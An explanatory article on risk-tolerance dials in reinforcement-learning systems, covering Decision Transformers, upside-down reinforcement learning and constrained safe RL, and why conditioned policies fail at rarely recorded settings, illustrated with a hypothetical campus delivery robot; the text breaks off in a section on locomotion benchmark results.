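# Risk-tolerance dials on AI systems and what happens at unfamiliar settings

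## What a risk setting is and how a model is trained to follow one

A risk-tolerance dial is an input that lets the deployer or user of an AI system choose how cautious the system should be without retraining it. The value they choose is the setting. It may be a number, such as a cap on a robot's safety penalties, a weight on harmlessness in a language model or the threshold of a content filter, or it may be a safety policy in plain words. Developers train such systems on some settings and not others, and users seldom know which. A user can therefore easily ask for a level of caution that was rare or absent in training, and the system's behaviour may not match the request.

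Consider a hypothetical delivery robot that carries parcels across a university campus, built from the same parts as existing research systems. Its owner can set the maximum number of near-collisions allowed per trip, and leaves it at ten all summer. When the students return in autumn, the owner lowers it to two and changes nothing else in the software. The robot should now slow down near people, take the wider path and arrive later.

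At every moment the robot is in some situation (its position, its speed, what its camera shows) and takes an action. The designer gives each step a reward, such as points for progress towards the address, and a cost, such as one for every near-collision. The total reward over a run is the return, and the costs add up in the same way. A trajectory, or recorded run, is a log of the situation, action, reward and cost at each step of a run. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action, and is usually a neural network. A conditioned policy takes in the setting as well as the situation, which is the only input to an ordinary policy.

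Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the owner's wish in the standard form of the field:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a run, $R$ its return, $C$ its total cost and $\kappa$ the cost limit. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over runs, which an owner might not expect. A robot with no near-collisions on nine trips and twenty on the tenth averages two per trip, so it satisfies a limit of two.

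Most earlier methods fix $\kappa$ before training, so each new limit requires a new training run. The straightforward approach, according to *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is to train several policies for different limits and let the robot switch between them. This takes one training run per limit and doesn't cover the limits in between. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements differ from one place of use to another. This is the practical reason for training a single policy that accepts any limit.

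### Training a network to follow a requested total

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known recipe for a conditioned policy. Its dial sets the requested return, and dials for cost came later. The recipe uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to continue a run much as a language model continues a text. The network learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs, which may come from policies of any quality.

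1. **Label.** For each step of each recorded run, the program adds up the reward that followed from that step to the end: $\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$. If a short trip earned 5, then 3, then 2 points, its three labels are 10, 5 and 2.
2. **Train.** The network receives the last few steps, each as a label, a situation and an action, and predicts the action that came next in the recording. Training penalises wrong predictions and nothing else. A high return earns the network no credit.
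3. **Request.** When the robot is in use there is no future to add up yet, so the user enters a desired return in the place where the label used to stand.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** The robot acts and receives a reward. The program subtracts that reward from the request and feeds the remainder back in with the new situation. A request for 10 becomes a request for 5 once the robot has earned 5. This goes on until the trip ends.

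In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes the shrinking request as a remaining budget. The comparison works well because the network receives a new instruction at every step, based on how the trip has gone so far, rather than planning the whole trip at the start.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a path-finding puzzle. An agent moves through a network of points and loses one point of reward per step until it reaches the goal. The training recordings contain only random wandering, but when the agent is asked at each point for the highest return possible from there, it takes the shortest path. The recordings included good moves scattered among bad ones, and the model can use the return labels to tell them apart.

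Schmidhuber (2019) had proposed giving the desired reward as an instruction two years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Conventional methods predict the reward that an action will bring, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning takes the desired reward as input and outputs an action, following commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". One of Schmidhuber's examples is close to the delivery robot. A robot must reach its charging station quickly without painful bumps against obstacles, and the user encodes this as a command for a small amount of pain and a small amount of time. The stretch between any two moments in a recorded run has its own duration and reward and can serve as a training example, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples.

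Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into working agents. They also wrote down what the network approximates, and the formula is simple enough to be useful throughout this subject:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator counts the recorded stretches that start in situation $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn a reward of $d^r$. The numerator counts how many of those start with action $a$. If forty stretches match the request and thirty of them start with a left turn, the policy turns left with 75% probability.

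If no stretch of the recordings matches the request, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and a lookup table would have no action to return. A neural network still outputs an action for any number someone types in, because it has fitted a smooth function through the requests that do occur in the data. Srivastava and colleagues want this behavior. They argue that an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a harder hit will make the ball go faster. Such guesses are often right, but the recordings contain no data at that setting to check them against, and this causes nearly every problem with unfamiliar settings.

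*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) orders related methods by the command they take. Upside-down reinforcement learning takes a desired return and a time horizon, a reward-conditioned policy takes only the desired return, and behavioural cloning takes no command and imitates the recordings. A conditioned policy whose dial has no effect has therefore reverted to imitation, and the robot's owner gets the typical recorded trip at every setting.

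Liu and colleagues applied the loop to safety by adding a second label for the cost still to come. An input of 80 and 10 sets a target of 80 points of reward and a limit of 10 points of cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned from the first number and the cost incurred from the second. The delivery robot with a limit of two near-collisions has one left after the first and none after the second.

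After a third, the remaining allowance is minus one. Costs are never negative, so no recorded run carries such a label. A setting that was ordinary at the start of the trip is now outside the data, just when the robot most needs to be careful. Srivastava and colleagues found the opposite problem with rewards. Each negative reward raises the remaining request, and enough of them push it above anything the agent could still earn. Their program caps the request at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Among the common benchmarks, they saw the problem only in LunarLander, a simulated landing task.

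### What the setting means

Two dials can look alike and ask for quite different things. The studies in later sections use six kinds.

| Meaning of the setting | Example for the delivery robot | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| A target to hit | Earn 80 points | Inside the model |
| A limit not to exceed | At most two near-collisions | Inside the model |
| A weight between goals | 0.7 for speed, 0.3 for safety | Inside the model |
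| A level of risk aversion | Plan for the worst 5% of trips instead of the average trip | Inside the model |
| A threshold on a separate score | Block any move that a collision detector rates above 0.2 | Outside the model |
| A policy in words | "Keep well clear of children, even if late" | Inside whichever model reads the text |

The difference between a target and a limit causes the most trouble, because the training method doesn't distinguish between them. Bai and colleagues explain that training rewards the network for matching its labels, while the user wants one of the two numbers as high as possible and the other only kept below a limit. A network trained to match labels treats "ten near-collisions" as a description of the trips to imitate. A robot given a limit of ten may then drive like the robots that had ten near-collisions, even on an empty path where it could easily have had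 none.

A command can state a relation, such as "more than this", instead of an exact value. Schmidhuber suggested training the network on such commands by showing it a run with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward the run earned, and switching on an extra input that means "more than". Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on commands like these in two small tasks, choosing between gambles and balancing a pole on a cart. The same method should work for costs. A trip with one near-collision is a valid example for a limit of one, two, five or ten, so runs that meet a strict limit would also serve as training examples for all the looser settings.

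A dial's effect also depends on where it acts. A dial inside the model is one of the network's inputs, so the network has to guess how to act at settings between and beyond the recorded labels, as described above. A dial outside the model can instead adjust a separate safety filter, which the network never sees. Bista's version of the loop has room for an optional filter of this kind, which checks the proposed action and may replace it before the robot carries it out. If the dial sets a threshold on a fixed score, a stricter setting blocks every action that a looser one blocks, and perhaps more. This holds only for a given list of actions, because on a real trip a blocked move changes the situations that come after it. It also remains uncertain whether the score measures risk well.

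When a risk setting is a policy written in words, it can be hard to tell whether a new policy is close to the ones in training, because paragraphs of text have no order like the one that places six between four and eight.

### Unfamiliar settings

A setting's coverage is how often its target outcome occurs in the training data. Suppose the robot's recordings contain several thousand trips with eight to twelve near-collisions each, thirty trips with four each, and no others. A setting can then be unfamiliar in three ways.

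A setting of four is rare. *SaFormer* (2023), another transformer for tasks with cost limits, gives an example of a rare setting. In a simulated running task, it kept to 11 of 12 limits. The one it broke was at the strictest tenth of a dataset with only 202 runs, so only about twenty recorded runs had costs that low. The other datasets had more than 1,000 runs each. The paper suggests that the small sample may be the reason and reports similar cases in two other environments. Rarity can also come from the training procedure. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best runs in the agent's memory, and warn that by the end of training the agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns. One agent's returns still tracked the requested ones closely over a wide range, but some other agents failed to produce very low returns on command.

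A setting of six falls between the recorded values. This is a problem if the network has learnt to match the number exactly, because it then has to produce behaviour halfway between the careful trips and the ordinary ones, with no recorded examples. If it has learnt to treat the number as a maximum, it can copy the trips with four near-collisions, which are already within the limit.

The owner's new setting, two, is outside the range of the recordings, as a setting of thirty would be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) says that requesting a return far above any recorded one asks the policy to extrapolate, and that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does there. The same is true of a cost limit lower than the cost of any recorded trip.

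When a model has two dials, whether the training data covers a setting depends on the combination of values. Bai and colleagues stress this for return and cost. The recordings may contain many fast trips and many careful ones, but hardly any that are both. The combination every owner would like is then rare in the data, even though each value is common.

No policy could fulfil some requests, such as a four-minute delivery through a dense crowd without a single near-collision. Liu and colleagues address a similar case, in which the requested reward is higher than any recorded run achieved at the requested cost limit. They note that it is hard to predict whether the policy will then earn the reward and exceed the limit, or stay within the limit and earn less. During training, they therefore generate conflicting pairs of this kind and match each with the highest-reward recorded run that stays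 within the limit, so that the network learns to give up reward first. However, they identify conflicts only from the recorded runs, so a policy better than any on record might fulfil some of these requests. Evaluations of a dial need to distinguish such requests from impossible ones, because failure at an impossible request shows little about how well the dial works beyond which of the two demands the policy failed to meet.

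### Four questions for every dial

Later sections cover the same four questions for each study. The first is whether moving the dial changes behaviour at all (sensitivity). The second is whether a more cautious setting makes behaviour more cautious, and never less (direction). The third is how close the achieved level comes to the requested one (accuracy). The fourth is what happens at settings beyond the trained range, where behaviour may stay at the nearest trained level (saturation) or break down (collapse).

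The table below uses invented figures to show each failure for the delivery robot. The robot's recorded trips had between four and twelve near-collisions, and each cell gives the average number per trip.

| | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 12 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a limit | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| No sensitivity | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong direction | 5 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
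| Poor accuracy | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Saturation | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Collapse | 14 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 35 |

A dial can lack sensitivity because of how the network is built. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined a Decision Transformer that they had trained on a simulated four-legged walker. A transformer blends its inputs using attention scores, which are weights that add up to one. Most of the weight went to the situations and very little to the requested return, which was almost lost as it passed through the network. Srivastava and colleagues had found a similar weakness in simpler networks. Results were very inconsistent when they just added the command as another input alongside the situation. Multiplying other signals by the command worked better, because an input used this way almost always affects the network's output.

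The data can also be at fault. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example with two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The recorded player used each equally often. Conditioning on winning produces a policy that picks the better machine only 50.5% of the time, although the best policy would always pick it, because the label "won" carries almost no information about which machine the player chose. The delivery robot has the same problem if near-collisions depend mostly on how crowded the path is. Its careful-looking trips are then largely the ones where the path was uncrowded, and imitating them does not make the path less crowded. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails, it fails visibly by leaving the policy almost unchanged. The proof requires that success occurs under the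 recorded policy, so it does not cover a network's guesses at settings with no recorded example.

A change in the wrong direction is arguably the worst failure for an owner who turns the dial to make the system safer. In the table, tightening the limit from eight to four raises near-collisions from six to nine. Summary statistics can hide this, because the correlation between requested and achieved values across the whole row is still high, at about 0.8. The only way to find a reversal is to compare neighbouring settings one by one.

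Correlation doesn't measure accuracy either. In the row with poor accuracy, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the robot exceeds every limit by half. So when Chen and colleagues report that requested and achieved returns are highly correlated on every task they tried, this doesn't show that the two were close. Tanaka and colleagues instead measure the average absolute gap between them, which suits a target. A limit is broken only by going over it, so Liu and colleagues divide the achieved cost by the limit and call a policy unsafe when the result is above one.

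Liu and colleagues also saw both saturation and collapse when they raised the cost limit past the highest cost in their data. The achieved cost of their own model levelled off and stayed safe. A simpler imitation policy, which received the limit as an extra part of the situation, collapsed, with its cost rising sharply in one task and its reward falling sharply in the others. Saturation was the good outcome in this test because every setting beyond the data's range was looser than the data. The owner of the delivery robot instead chose a setting stricter than the data. If behaviour saturates there, the robot drives exactly as it would at a setting of four, so a request for two near-collisions produces four, twice the limit.

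## What theory says about settings with little training data

Srivastava and colleagues' counting formula has an exact version for unlimited data, and most of the theory of conditioned policies starts there. Call the policy behind the recordings $\beta$, so that $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it took action $a$ in situation $s$. The user requests an outcome $F$, such as 80 points of reward and 10 of cost from here to the end of the run. A network that fits the recordings perfectly gives each action the share it had among the recorded runs with that outcome. Bayes' rule turns this share into

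$$\pi_F(a \mid s) = P_\beta(a \mid s, F) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(F \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(F \mid s)}$$

The fraction is how often the outcome followed action $a$, divided by how often it occurred overall. If the fraction is above one, the action becomes more common than in the recordings.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork. In 80% of recorded trips it went left through the main square, and in 20% it went right, around the back. 5% of the trips through the square and 60% of those around the back ended without a near-collision, which is 16% of all trips. Requesting zero near-collisions multiplies the back route's share by 0.60/0.16, from 20% to 75%, so the robot still crosses the square 25% of the time.

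Bai and colleagues apply the formula to a return and a cost together. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it with probability densities, for totals that can take any value in a range. In every version, the ideal policy only reweights recorded behaviour. An action that $\beta$ never took still has zero probability, so if no recorded robot stopped to let a crowd pass, no setting of the dial makes the ideal policy stop for one.

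Like the counting formula, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 when no recorded run from situation $s$ had outcome $F$. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues give an example in which the best possible request has this problem. The training objective also leaves this case undefined. It adds up one penalty per recorded step, $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$, where $g$ is the return that the run actually earned. A return that no run earned never appears in the sum, so the network's output for it doesn't affect the loss. Two networks can therefore fit the recordings equally well but behave differently at the missing setting, where one may drive very slowly and the other at full speed.

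### A bound on the gap between request and result

At settings that do occur in the data, the question is how close the result comes to the request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for the ideal policy, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. It needs three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded runs earn exactly the requested return.
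- **Near-determinism.** Every action has one usual result, and the probability of any other is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The request shrinks by the reward earned at each step, as in the subtraction loop of the Decision Transformer.

If a run lasts $H$ steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, then

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average achieved return} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

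Bai and colleagues (2026) extend this to requests that specify both a return and a cost. Their $\alpha$ is the fraction of runs that match both numbers, and each number has a bound of the same form, up to a constant factor.

The formula contains $\varepsilon H^2$ because something unusual happens during a run with probability at most $\varepsilon H$, and it can lower the score by at most $H$ points. The $1/\alpha$ comes from runs that matched the request by accident. At any one step, accidents affect at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. But if only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs match the request, accidents could account for as much as $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the matches, and the ideal policy copies those along with the rest.

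In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs recorded from the same starting point, 700 have high return and high cost, and one has high return and low cost. If these frequencies are the true probabilities, the factor in brackets is $1/0.7 + 2 \approx 3.4$ for the common combination and $1/0.001 + 2 = 1{,}002$ for the rare one. With 100 steps and an unusual result once in a million actions ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), and ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 0.034 points for the common combination and 10 points for the rare one, out of a possible 100. With an unusual result once in 10,000 actions, the bounds are 3.4 and 1,002 points. No policy can miss by more than 100 points, so the bound of 1,002 is uninformative.

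The bound also doesn't show that the policy fails, since an upper limit of 1,002 on the error is compatible with an error of zero. The single careful run may contain the actions the robot needs. A single run is also a poor basis for estimating $\alpha$. One careful run in 1,000 is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any $\alpha$ above zero. Without chance, the actions that produced an outcome once will produce it again, so a setting that appears in one run in 1,000 has the same guarantee as one that appears in 700. Only a setting with no coverage at all is still a problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive from this that requesting the best achievable return yields the best policy, provided the recordings contain that return.

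When outcomes are partly random, though, the bound can be close to the truth. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a choice between two actions, shown here with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The good action earns one point 90% of the time and the bad action 10% of the time, but the recorded policy chose the good action only 10% of the time. Runs that earned a point are therefore split evenly between the two actions, and a policy conditioned on a return of one point picks each half the time. It averages 0.5 points, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on zero points, the only other return in the data, does worse.

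Bai and colleagues bound the requested cost minus the achieved cost, which restricts how far the achieved cost can fall below the request. An owner who wants a limit worries instead that the cost will exceed the request. The paper's discussion treats the bound as if it worked in both directions, and a two-sided version appears to follow, because the steps of the proof limit the absolute size of the gap.

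### Limited data

A trained network only approximates the ideal policy, and here rarity matters even without chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the additional loss:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat{\pi}_f) \;\le\; \frac{C_f}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat{\pi})}$$

$J$ is the average return, $\pi_f$ is the ideal policy for the request, and $\hat{\pi}_f$ is the trained policy. $L$ measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the ideal ones, averaged over all recorded situations and returns. $C_f$ is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any situation more often than the recorded policy did.

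This formula has no $\varepsilon$ to cancel a small $\alpha$, because $L$ is an average. A setting that accounts for one run in 1,000 contributes about a thousandth of $L$, so a network can have a very low average error and still be badly wrong at that setting. The coverage condition is also stricter, because it has to hold in every situation and not only at the start. The delivery robot violates this condition when it has just had one more near-collision than allowed and its remaining allowance is minus one.

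In the version of the bound for a fixed amount of data, the part of the error that more data can reduce shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs. In the example above, the coverage of the two requests differs by a factor of 700, so the owner would need $700^4$, or about 240 billion, times as many runs to give the rare request as good a guarantee as the common one. This figure applies to the guarantee and may overstate how much data a robot needs, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate. Another part of the error comes from the limits of the network. More data does not reduce this part, and the bound multiplies it by $1/\alpha$ as well.

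The dependence on coverage can provably be severe even in a task with no randomness. Suppose the first move leads to one of two places. In the better place, each correct move earns one point, but the recorded policy makes the correct move only 10% of the time. In the worse place, each correct move earns half a point, and the recorded policy makes it half the time. Earning three points takes three correct moves in the better place (a probability of 1 in 1,000) or six in the worse place (1 in 64). Runs with three points therefore come mostly from the worse place, so a policy asked for three points goes there. Only a return above $H/2$ reliably indicates the better place, and the probability of recording one is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

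Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem because they estimate the value of each move separately and build up from there. They need recordings of the individual moves, but not of a whole excellent run. However, current versions that use neural networks are often unstable.

### When luck decides the outcome

Even with good coverage, a conditioned policy can choose badly when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose action A has a penalty of 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, while action B always has a penalty of 1. A's average penalty is 10, so a cautious user would want B. If the recorded policy took each action half the time, 45% of runs had zero penalty, so a request for zero penalty is very well covered. But all of those runs took A, so the ideal conditioned policy picks A every time, and its average penalty is ten times that of B.

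| Request | Share of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (recorded behaviour) | 50% | 5.5 |
| Cost of exactly 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Cost of at most 1 | 47% | 5.3 |
| Cost of exactly 0 | 100% | 10 |

An owner who tightens the request from exactly 1 to exactly 0 raises the average cost from 1 to 10, even with perfect training on unlimited data and good coverage of both settings. Treating the number as a maximum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because nine in ten of the runs with A still qualify.

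Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a similar example with rewards. One action always pays 1 point. Another pays 1 point half the time but averages −2.5, and the third action is also a losing gamble. The recorded policy picks each action a third of the time. Of the runs that earned 1 point, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled, so a policy trained on these runs and asked for 1 point gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data does not help, since the recordings already give the exact proportions. Paster and colleagues also found that more data made no difference in a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where a Decision Transformer won roughly 60% of games whether it was trained on 5% of the data or all five million frames.

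They also prove that, among requests with some coverage, a conditioned policy can reliably meet exactly those where knowing that a run met the request gives no information about how the environment responded to the actions. "Cost zero" fails this test because it reveals that A's gamble succeeded, while "took action B" passes.

Their remedy is to label each recorded run with the average return of its group instead of its own return. A network sorts the runs into groups, and an opposing training objective removes from the grouping any information that would help predict the environment's chance events. In the game 2048, the resulting policy could win between 30% and 80% of the time, depending on the request. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to details such as the learning rate.

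In the example with costs, this remedy would label every run with A as 10 and every run with B as 1. A request for 1 then correctly produces B. A request for zero, which used to have 45% coverage, now has none. The user could never have gotten zero on average, but the old labels hid this.

### Requests that combine parts of different runs

Some requests are achievable even though no recorded run achieved them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that conditioned policies can fail to meet such requests, even in a task with two steps, two actions and no randomness. At each step, one action earns 1 point and the other earns nothing, so the best total is 2. The recordings contain two runs, one that took the bad action and then the good one, and one that did the reverse. Each run earned 1 point, and together they cover every action at every step.

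Now a user asks for 2 points. No run has this label, so the result depends on how the network handles an unfamiliar request. Zhou and colleagues assume that it blends its responses to recorded cases that end in the same situation. At the first step the only recorded label is 1, and each action appears once with that label. The policy therefore picks the bad action half the time, and after that it can no longer earn 2 points. Under this assumption, a policy whose only inputs are the current situation and the remaining request averages at most 1.5 points.

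The example also applies to a cost limit. Suppose one robot drove carelessly across the square and carefully through the car park, another did the opposite, and each had one near-collision. The recordings show how to cross both places safely, but a request for a trip with no near-collisions is outside the data.

A second theorem in the paper needs no assumption about how networks treat unfamiliar requests. It applies to policies that see the current situation and the remaining request but no history. In a two-step version, the actions are "left" and "right", and the correct one earns 1 point:

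| | Correct actions | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Right, then left | Left–left and right–right |
| Task 2 | Left, then left | Left–right and right–left |

Every run earns 1 point in total. Once each step is labelled with the reward still to come, the two datasets contain the same entries, so any training method produces the same policy from both. But the first move towards 2 points is "right" in one task and "left" in the other, so the policy loses half a point or more on average in at least one of them.

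Zhou and colleagues address this by generating the missing runs. They train a model of the environment, let an imitation of the recorded policy act inside it, and keep only simulated runs that beat the best recorded return. The conditioned policy then trains on those runs. In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, this policy averaged 91.5, while a Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. For a dial, the method amounts to creating training data for an unfamiliar setting, so the result depends on how accurate the environment model is. The paper leaves environments with random outcomes as an open problem.

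A developer could also let the system collect the missing runs in the real environment. After training on recordings, the Online Decision Transformer does this by acting on a request for an expert-level return, adding the resulting runs to its data and continuing to train. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) use the coverage bound to explain why this method makes little progress when the original recordings are poor.

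Yan and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can land far from its average. If recorded returns average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, at most 1 run in 16 can earn 40 or more, and at most 1 in 144 can earn 80 or more. They show that for requests above every recorded return, $1/\alpha$ grows at least with the square of the request, or with its 1.5th power if returns vary continuously. The result holds with high probability, under assumptions about how likely unrecorded high returns are.

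They then conclude that the achieved return must fall as the request rises, because the bound is tight. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. A bound on the shortfall is tight if some task reaches it, so the shortfall on other tasks need not grow when the bound does. The calculation does establish that the guarantee weakens quickly as the request rises.

A small example in the same paper is more convincing. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but all the recorded picks lie near the two ends, where rewards are low. A conditioned policy learns how the action varies with the return, but improving requires information about how the return varies with the action, which its training doesn't provide. The Online Decision Transformer never found the peak, whereas a standard algorithm that estimates the reward of each action found it quickly. Adding a training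 signal about how the return varies with the action also helped in larger tasks. In one simulated running task with recordings from a random policy, it raised the final score from about 2 to 59, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

### What exact conditioning guarantees

These results are mostly negative, but they compare the policy with the request or with the best possible policy. Russo instead compares it with the recorded behaviour, which gives the guarantee mentioned earlier that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. "Success" here is any yes-or-no outcome, such as a trip with no near-collisions.

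The proof also shows how large the improvement is. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ in situation $s$, if the recorded policy makes all later choices. Russo defines the action-influence as

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

where $a$ varies as it did in the recordings. This number equals the relative improvement from changing the choice in that situation alone. It also equals the size of the change in the policy, measured by a standard statistical distance called the chi-squared divergence.

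At the robot's fork, $Q$ is 5% for the square and 60% for the back route, with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 22%. The action-influence is therefore $(0.22/0.16)^2 \approx 1.89$. Conditioning raises the success rate at the fork from 16% to 46%, a relative increase of 1.89, but always taking the back route would give 60%. For Russo's two nearly identical slot machines, the action-influence and the relative improvement are both 0.0001.

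Developers can therefore check how sensitive behavior is to the dial without running the robot again, by comparing the action probabilities at a given setting with those of the recorded policy. If the two hardly differ, the dial has almost no effect at that setting. A large difference is less informative in practice, because it equals an improvement only when the conditioning is exact.

The guarantee covers only the success criterion. In the example with actions A and B, conditioning on zero cost raises the share of zero-cost runs from 45% to 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but it also raises the average cost from 5.5 to 10. Russo analyses this as a mismatch between a proxy and the real objective, and illustrates it with 100 gambles. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, with payouts that vary between very low and very high, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Defining success as a payout above a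 moderately high threshold singles out the reliable gamble and helps a great deal. If the threshold is too high, it favours the volatile gambles, and the resulting policy is worse than picking at random. So a more demanding setting can help up to a point and then do harm, even with exact conditioning.

One definition of success avoids the mismatch by scaling each run's outcome to between 0 and 1, then labeling the run a success at random with that probability. With costs scaled so that 100 becomes 0 and no cost becomes 1, conditioning on success lowers the average cost in the A and B example from 5.5 to about 5.3. The improvement is tiny because most runs with either action count as successes.

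Russo gives one result for trained networks. If a network's loss on the successful runs exceeds the ideal by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from that of the ideal policy by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ measures how far the situations in successful runs differ from those the policy will meet. $M$ is 1 when each action has only one possible result, as in text generation, where each new word is added to the text so far. In that case, an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Coverage does not appear in the formula because $\Delta$ is measured only on successful runs, but it still matters because a developer with one successful run in 1,000 has very little data for reducing $\Delta$.

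### How networks behave where the theorems stop

None of these bounds accounts for how far a requested setting is from those in the data. Suppose the robot's recordings include trips with four near-collisions and trips with eight to twelve. Limits of six and six hundred both have zero coverage, so the formulas treat them alike, though a real network would presumably behave differently at each. A bound for cost limits between trained values is an exception, and is discussed with the experiments on cost limits.

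Most of the results rest on assumptions that remove the problem of limited data. Bai and colleagues assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, and Russo sets aside finite data and imperfect networks except in the one result above. Brandfonbrener and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem, pointing out that a small and suitably structured network can use low-return runs to learn about high-return ones, which is the kind of generalisation a dial relies on. Their bound accounts for this only through a smaller number of candidate policies, and it does not predict the network's output at a return that nobody recorded.

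They tested this in a simulated task in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. No recorded run went all the way from the start to the goal, but some went from the start towards the top and others from the left side to the goal. When given a target return that no run from the start had earned, a simple network still did well, while a transformer that sees the whole history kept reproducing the recorded runs to the top. They then added runs that went from the start to the right, away from the useful ones, and the simple network failed too. They concluded that it had been defaulting to the recorded behaviour all along instead of responding to the unfamiliar target, and that this behaviour happened to lead somewhere useful in the first dataset.

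If the delivery robot's network did the same with a limit of two near-collisions, the robot would drive as in most of its recorded trips, with eight to twelve near-collisions, and wouldn't even match the careful trips with four.

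## Simulated control tasks in which the user asks for a total reward

Researchers have tested requests for a total reward mostly in two kinds of simulation. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. The robot may be a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a flat "half-cheetah" or a four-legged ant. In the Atari tasks, the system plays old video games and the reward is the score. A simulator can run thousands of requests without risk of injury.

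The locomotion recordings come from a public collection called D4RL, in three grades. Medium data come from a single policy about a third as good as an expert. Medium-replay data record an agent's training up to that level, so their quality ranges from very poor to fair. Medium-expert data combine medium runs with expert ones. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert or, in Atari, a professional gamer.

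### Early results with the Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on medium-replay data and on half a million steps of Atari play, then varied the requested return over a wide range. Requested and achieved returns were correlated, and on Pong, half-cheetah and walker they were almost equal, so the dial was accurate on those tasks.

On Seaquest, a submarine game, asking for a return higher than any in the recordings still raised the score. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the Seaquest model scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. When the recordings are this poor, a small change in behaviour may be enough to beat the best of them.

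The Decision Transformer paper also compares its model with plain imitation of the best 10% of the recordings. On the medium and medium-replay robot tasks, the two did about equally well (average scores of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for imitation). This fits the theoretical result that an ideal conditioned policy only reweights recorded behaviour. On the much smaller Atari datasets, the Decision Transformer usually scored far higher (267.5 against 28.5 on Breakout), so it must have learnt something from the weaker recordings too.

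### A simple network that collapses

RvS ("reinforcement learning via supervised learning") provides a return dial without a transformer, using a small ordinary network that sees only the current situation and the request. It expresses the request as an average per remaining step. If a robot still has to earn 300 points in 100 steps, the network receives the number 3. Rawat notes that RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most locomotion tasks with a small fraction of the parameters.

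RvS and the Decision Transformer can behave very differently when the requested return is outside the recorded range. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained both on the three grades of walker data and raised the requested return past the best recorded one. With medium and medium-expert data, the performance of both held steady. With medium-replay data, where most runs have low returns, RvS peaked near the best recorded return and then fell sharply (collapse, in the terms used here), while the Decision Transformer stayed level (saturation).

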